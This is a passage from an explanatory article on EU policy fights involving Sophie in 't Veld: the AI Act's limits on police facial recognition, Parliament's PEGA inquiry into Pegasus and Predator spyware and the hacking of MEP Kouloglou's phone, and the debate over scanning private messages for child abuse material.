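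Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative who usually opposed EU legislation, gave perhaps the best reply. He said exceptions start with terrorists and missing children and then spread to other suspects. To find one child, the cameras must scan everyone who walks past, and a city that has installed them for emergencies has the means to use them every day. In 't Veld had raised a similar worry about passenger data but did not make the point in this debate.

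### What the law allows

The final law is closer to the Commission's original proposal than to the text in 't Veld supported. The table compares the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) as adopted with Parliament's position on live and recorded images, which Pingen (2023) summarised in *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*.

| | Parliament's position, 2023 | The law as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public by police | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
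| Live identification in public by others | Banned | Not banned by the Act; privacy law still applies |
| Identification from recordings | Only to prosecute serious crimes, after a judge's approval | Allowed for specific investigations, with weaker controls |
| Untargeted scraping of faces to build a database | Banned | Banned |
| National security | No general exclusion | Outside the Act |

Article 5 sets out the three exceptions. Police may use live recognition to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find someone suspected of one of 16 types of serious crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Commission had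 originally proposed 32 types and a threshold of three years.

A police force cannot rely on these exceptions until its country has passed a law permitting such use. It must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Before each use, a court or an independent authority must agree that it is necessary and proportionate. The police must also limit the search to particular people, places and times. In an emergency they may start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They may not take a decision that harms someone based on a match alone.

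The rules for recordings are looser. Police looking for a suspect need approval from a court or administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours after they begin. They need no approval for a first attempt to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, such as footage of a robber's face. Identifying unknown faces is one of the main reasons police want this technology, so the exemption covers a lot of ordinary work. The Act does forbid untargeted searches with no connection to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

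The Act's national security exclusion covers any system used exclusively for that purpose, even if a private company operates it. This leaves part of in 't Veld's 2020 question open, since her letter concerned intelligence agencies as well as police. The Act clearly prohibits untargeted scraping, Clearview's core business, but regulators face the same difficulty in enforcing the ban against a company with no presence in Europe.

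### The rules in 2026

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules on police use of recordings are among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026, nearly two years after in 't Veld left, Parliament approved an amending law that postpones those requirements to December 2027. Until then, the police must still follow existing data protection rules, including the strict necessity test that the Board applied to Clearview.

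The amending law also bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nude images. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left welcomed the ban but accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. Renew, in 't Veld's former group, complained that the simplification did not go far enough.

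The distinction between live and recorded images has caused a dispute. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law to let the authorities ban Pride marches and the police use facial recognition to identify participants. Attending a banned march is a minor offence and falls well outside the exceptions in Article 5. However, those limits apply only to real-time systems, and the Hungarian police used recorded images. Campaigners argued that the police could match the images so quickly that the system counted as real-time, which the Act defines as identification without significant delay.

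## What did she want done about spyware and the scanning of private messages?

In 't Veld, the rapporteur of Parliament's spyware inquiry (PEGA), proposed that governments stop using spyware until they met four conditions, which she thought any responsible government could meet. Parliament adopted the substance of her proposal in June 2023 but could not impose it, and by October 2026 the Commission had not proposed a law on spyware. Other MEPs led work on the related dispute over whether messaging companies should scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse.

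### What spyware gives its user

An operator can install spyware on a phone in another country, sometimes without the owner clicking on anything. The operator can then read messages as they arrive, track the phone's location and switch on its microphone and camera.

PEGA's final report, the European Parliament's *Verslag over het onderzoek naar vermeende inbreuken op en gevallen van wanbeheer* (2023), explains why spyware goes further than a phone tap. A tap picks up conversations from the day it starts, while spyware also opens the old messages, files and passwords on the phone. A judge who sets start and end dates for the operation therefore hardly limits what the police can see. The operator can also use stolen login details to impersonate the owner. Spyware leaves few traces, and an expert who does find it often can't tell who sent it.

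The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO told the committee that it had sold Pegasus in at least 14 EU countries and since ended its contracts with two of them. Most people assume those two were Poland and Hungary, but neither NSO nor the Israeli government has confirmed it. The other product that came up repeatedly in the inquiry was Predator, from Intellexa.

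### An inquiry without cooperation

In July 2021 the Pegasus Project, a group of journalists and researchers, reported on a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that Pegasus users may have targeted. Parliament set up the PEGA committee in March 2022 at Renew's request. The committee held more than 30 meetings and heard nearly 250 people, according to Renew Europe's *EU-wide rules to stop governments' illegal spying on citizens needed* (2023). It also commissioned studies and sent delegations to Israel, Poland, Greece, Cyprus, Hungary and Spain.

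Governments told the committee very little. Polish ministries refused to meet its delegation, and the interior minister declined an invitation to speak to it. By November 2022, in 't Veld knew of answers from only five governments, plus a joint letter in which the Council declined to answer on behalf of them all. She relied instead on hearings, press investigations, public records and conversations with people whose phones had been hacked.

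These sources could still provide hard evidence. In Poland, a former head of the national audit office showed a Senate committee two invoices for spyware bought for the anti-corruption bureau. The money, 25 million zlotys, came from a Justice Ministry fund for crime victims, although Polish law allowed the bureau to be funded only from the state budget.

### What the committee found

In 't Veld published her draft on 8 November 2022. It focused on Poland, Hungary, Greece, Spain and Cyprus, and described abuse by governments that spied on their critics and by companies that exported spyware from the EU to repressive regimes. She said Europe had become a "gangsta's paradise" for spyware companies, and told the committee that the industry used Cyprus and Bulgaria as export hubs, Luxembourg for its banking and Ireland for its low taxes.

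The committee adopted the final report on 8 May 2023 by 30 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. According to *Spyware*, a press release the European Parliament issued after the vote, the committee found that Poland had a system of surveillance designed to keep the ruling majority in power, and it regarded the use of spyware in Hungary as part of a deliberate campaign to destroy media freedom.

It found no authoritarian strategy of that kind in Greece, where people had used spyware case by case for political and financial gain after the government weakened fairly sound legal safeguards. Cyprus mattered mainly as a hub for exporting spyware.

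The committee was least critical of Spain. It thought the country's courts were independent and its safeguards sufficient, but it wanted a full investigation of 47 cases in which nobody knew who had authorised the spying. Most of the known targets in Spain were supporters of Catalan independence. Carles Puigdemont, the former Catalan president and a member of PEGA, complained that the report "followed the Spanish government line", while Jordi Cañas, a Spanish liberal from in 't Veld's own group, said it was full of "lies", according to ElNacional.cat.

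### The argument about her sources

The committee had first debated the draft on 29 November 2022. Most groups praised her work, but several wanted firmer proof, according to an automated, unofficial transcript edited by Wurster and published as *Die EU muss handeln und Staatstrojaner kontrollieren*.

Vladimír Bilčík, a Slovak Christian Democrat, objected to phrases such as "it is believed by some", asking who believed it and on what grounds. He and Eva Kaili, a Greek socialist, wanted the report to separate established facts from assumptions. Bilčík also thought that it was not the committee's job to establish anyone's criminal guilt. Elissavet Vozemberg-Vriondi, a Greek Christian Democrat, pointed out that her government denied using Predator, and that a rich private client could have paid for it.

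In 't Veld conceded that her evidence would not prove everything in court and that some of her claims might be wrong, but she had given 989 footnotes so that readers could check them. She also accused her colleagues of inconsistency, because Parliament had named a room and a prize after Daphne Caruana Galizia, the murdered Maltese journalist, yet now treated journalism as a poor source. She recalled an earlier inquiry into secret CIA prisons in Europe, when members dismissed the evidence as hearsay until President Bush confirmed the prisons existed.

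Hannah Neumann, who negotiated for the Greens, had a simpler reply: governments that disliked the draft's facts could come and present their own.

The CIA example shows that reporters can be right when governments deny everything, but it doesn't confirm any particular claim about Greece or Spain, so Bilčík's request was reasonable. Later events in Poland supported her. In April 2024, under a new government, the prosecutor general reported that the Polish services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, though some of those operations may have been justified.

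The Greek case is less settled. Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials in July 2024. In February 2026 an Athens court sentenced four people connected with the spyware business, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026). Greek courts have convicted no government official, but researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines hacked phones, state as fact that the Greek government abused Predator extensively.

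### From a moratorium to conditions

In 't Veld did not ask for a permanent ban. She accepted that spyware could be legitimate in exceptional cases of terrorism or serious crime, and described her proposal as a "smart moratorium" that each country could end for itself. A government would have to

- bring its law into line with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice;
- investigate every allegation of abuse fully;
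- withdraw any spyware export licence that broke EU rules;
- let Europol take part in investigations of illegal use.

She admitted that the first and third conditions only repeated what the law already required, which made them hard to oppose in principle.

Some members thought this was too weak. The Greens wanted an immediate halt to all use, sale and export, followed by an international ban on the most intrusive products. The Left wanted a complete ban. Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, opposed any moratorium because spyware helped fight terrorism. He preferred national laws that would list the permitted uses and have independent judges control them.

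Lenaers, who chaired PEGA, also considered spyware a legitimate tool. "Instead of banning spyware", he said after the final vote, the EU should make sure that governments met requirements such as court authorisation and independent oversight. His position was closer to in 't Veld's than the word "moratorium" suggests, since she too would have let governments keep using spyware if they met her conditions.

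The recommendation that the committee adopted in May kept all four conditions, which European Business Review's *EU Parliament calls for ‘de facto moratorium’ on spyware* (2023) treated as effectively a moratorium. The full Parliament approved the recommendation on 15 June 2023 by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Spyware*. The full chamber did not vote on the committee's report of findings.

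Parliament also wanted EU rules on police use of spyware. An independent court would have to approve each use beforehand, for a defined purpose and a limited time. The police could not access the data of politicians, doctors or journalists, or communications between lawyers and clients, without evidence of criminal activity. Afterwards they would have to inform the target and anyone else whose data they had seen, such as a friend who had exchanged messages with the target.

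Notification matters because people cannot challenge hacking they never learn about. At a press conference in May, in 't Veld asked what use it was to send victims to the same national authorities that were spying on them. Parliament's response included an EU Tech Lab, an independent institute that would examine phones for spyware, as Citizen Lab does.

EDRi was disappointed, as the title of its response makes clear: EDRi's *PEGA Committee does not go all the way on spyware regulation* (2023).

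### Who decides what national security means?

The hardest demand for governments to accept was a common EU definition of national security as a ground for surveillance. Several had told PEGA that their use of spyware was a matter of national security and therefore outside EU law. The committee replied that the Court of Justice had ruled out such a blanket claim in the Privacy International case.

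In Renew Europe's *Common EU rules needed to stop governments' illegal spying on citizens*, In 't Veld called national security, as some governments invoked it, "an area of lawlessness where citizens are left unprotected". Lebreton thought her draft was a federalist attack on a power that belongs to the member states. She answered that she had nothing against the concept of national security but wanted clear limits to it. If governments could not agree on a European definition, she said, each should at least write its own into law, so that people could know when the special rules applied.

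Her fallback, national definitions, was more practical than a binding common definition, which would meet strong legal and political resistance because of the exemption in the EU Treaty. However, a government could write its definition broadly enough to cover its critics.

### What the Commission did

The Commission proposed no new legislation in its written reply, which Pitz published in *EU-Abgeordnete erwägen zweiten Staatstrojaner-Ausschuss*. It condemned illegal surveillance but expected national authorities and courts to investigate it. It said it could not take over national decisions on export licences, and that Europol could act only in agreement with the country concerned. It thought a Tech Lab might take too much time and money. It was considering a non-legislative document to clarify where EU law applies in matters of national security.

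In 't Veld called the reply a "non-answer" and sarcastically congratulated Europe on becoming the world's official spyware paradise. Lenaers found it "completely useless". In 't Veld then suggested a second committee of inquiry, but Lenaers and López Aguilar, the chair of LIBE, wanted the first one's recommendations carried out before starting another. In November 2023 Parliament voted 425 to 108 to regret the Commission's failure to follow up, according to its *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* (2023).

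The Commission was right that it cannot direct national intelligence services, but it could at least have proposed rules for police spyware, since the EU already has a directive on how the police handle personal data. Neumann told The Record, in *Spyware found on phone of European Parliament member probing it*, that the Commission had held back because national governments find spyware useful for their police and intelligence services.

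One law did follow, the European Media Freedom Act, though the Commission had proposed it before PEGA finished. It limits the use of spyware against journalists, and those limits have applied since August 2025. It does not protect opposition politicians, lawyers or activists in general.

In 't Veld kept raising the subject of spyware until she left Parliament. In February 2024, after two more MEPs learned that their phones had been targeted, she criticised the Commission, the Council and her own colleagues, who had left the chamber almost empty for the debate (Agence Europe, *Spying on elected representatives and journalists*). Later that year, Parliament's research service judged that the countries involved in the scandal were making uneven progress towards Parliament's standards (EPRS, 2024).

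Panagiotopoulos (2026) found in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* that by October 2026 the Commission had still not proposed a spyware law and maintained that existing law was the right framework. Yet Panagiotopoulos counted at least 18 EU officials and 10 MEPs among the targets, and the Commission had acknowledged in a July 2022 letter to in 't Veld that checks on several of its staff's devices found signs of hacking.

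### A hacked member of the committee

One of the ten MEPs was Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist who sat on PEGA as a substitute member. In May 2026 he asked Citizen Lab to examine his iPhone. *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) concluded with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023.

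The first infection came 18 days before in 't Veld published her draft, while members were discussing it by text message and email and planning their visit to Greece and Cyprus. The second came during the final drafting. The attackers could therefore have read the committee's confidential exchanges, including what it intended to say about particular governments. The researchers did not establish which documents the attackers took.

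Kouloglou blamed the Greek government. Scott-Railton and colleagues found no indication of that, and knew of no evidence that Greece had ever had Pegasus. An email address used in the first attack also appeared in attacks on exiled Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists. The researchers took this as a sign of a single Pegasus customer with permission to operate in several European countries, but did not name the customer. In October 2026 Kouloglou was preparing legal action in Belgium, according to *Ex-Europarlementslid zint op juridische stappen na hacking met spyware in België* (Verberckmoes, 2026).

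Two years after In 't Veld left office, Štandard's *Former Greek MEP Targeted by Pegasus Spyware* (2026) paraphrased her as warning that the unchecked spread of spyware was making it possible to put almost anyone under surveillance. Kouloglou's case also supports what she told the committee in 2022, that members had their phones checked but could never be quite sure. He learned of the hacking more than three years after it began, and he did not remember receiving the warnings Apple had sent him.

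### Scanning private messages

Spyware lets an operator search one chosen person's phone, while the dispute over child sexual abuse material (CSAM) concerns software that checks the messages of everyone who uses a service.

A company finds known abuse images by computing a digital fingerprint of each picture that users send and comparing it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have confirmed as abuse. The fingerprint stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture. This method makes few mistakes, but it cannot find new images.

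For that, companies use classifiers, programs trained on examples to estimate how likely it is that a picture shows abuse. Similar programs detect patterns in text that suggest grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Both kinds make more mistakes, since a family's beach photo can resemble abuse and a teenager's flirtation can resemble grooming. If a classifier wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand, a service carrying a billion pictures a day would produce a million false alarms daily. Passenger screening produces false alarms in the same way, but on a smaller scale.

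End-to-end encryption makes scanning harder still. Only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt a message, so the company cannot read it on its servers. To scan pictures, the company would have to weaken the encryption or check each picture on the sender's phone before encrypting it. Supporters of checks on the phone say the message stays encrypted in transit and the company learns only about matches. Critics answer that the conversation is no longer confidential if software inspects it first, and that a government could later order companies to search for other things.

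In 't Veld was not the rapporteur for either of the EU's two scanning laws. The EU's confidentiality rules began to cover messaging apps in December 2020, which left voluntary scanning without a clear legal basis. The first law was a temporary exemption from those rules that allowed companies to scan messages but did not require them to. Its rapporteur was Birgit Sippel, a German socialist, and Parliament approved it in July 2021 by 537 votes to 133.

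In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law under which a court or independent authority could order a company to scan for known images, new images and grooming, even on encrypted services. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish Christian Democrat, was the rapporteur, and Hilde Vautmans, a Belgian liberal, followed the proposal for Renew.

The group's position is not evidence of in 't Veld's own. The PEGA recommendation she drafted, the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission*, states that nobody should weaken end-to-end encryption. That would rule out forcing companies to break it, but leaves open whether they may scan unencrypted messages.

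Child-protection groups have a serious case against putting encryption first. When Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU in December 2020 because of legal uncertainty, the American centre that collects companies' reports of abuse received 58% fewer reports from the EU over the next 18 weeks. The abuse itself had presumably not fallen that much. Not every report leads to a rescue, and many concern copies of old images. But some lead the police to a child who is still being abused, and encryption hides those cases too.

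In November 2023 Parliament settled on a narrower version. A judge could order scanning only for people or groups reasonably suspected of a link to child abuse, and end-to-end encrypted services would be exempt. This would spare most users from scanning but miss offenders not yet under suspicion.

The governments spent two more years trying to agree. In November 2025 they dropped compulsory scanning from their position and proposed to make voluntary scanning permanent. At the end of that year they had not agreed on a final text with Parliament, and the temporary exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026.
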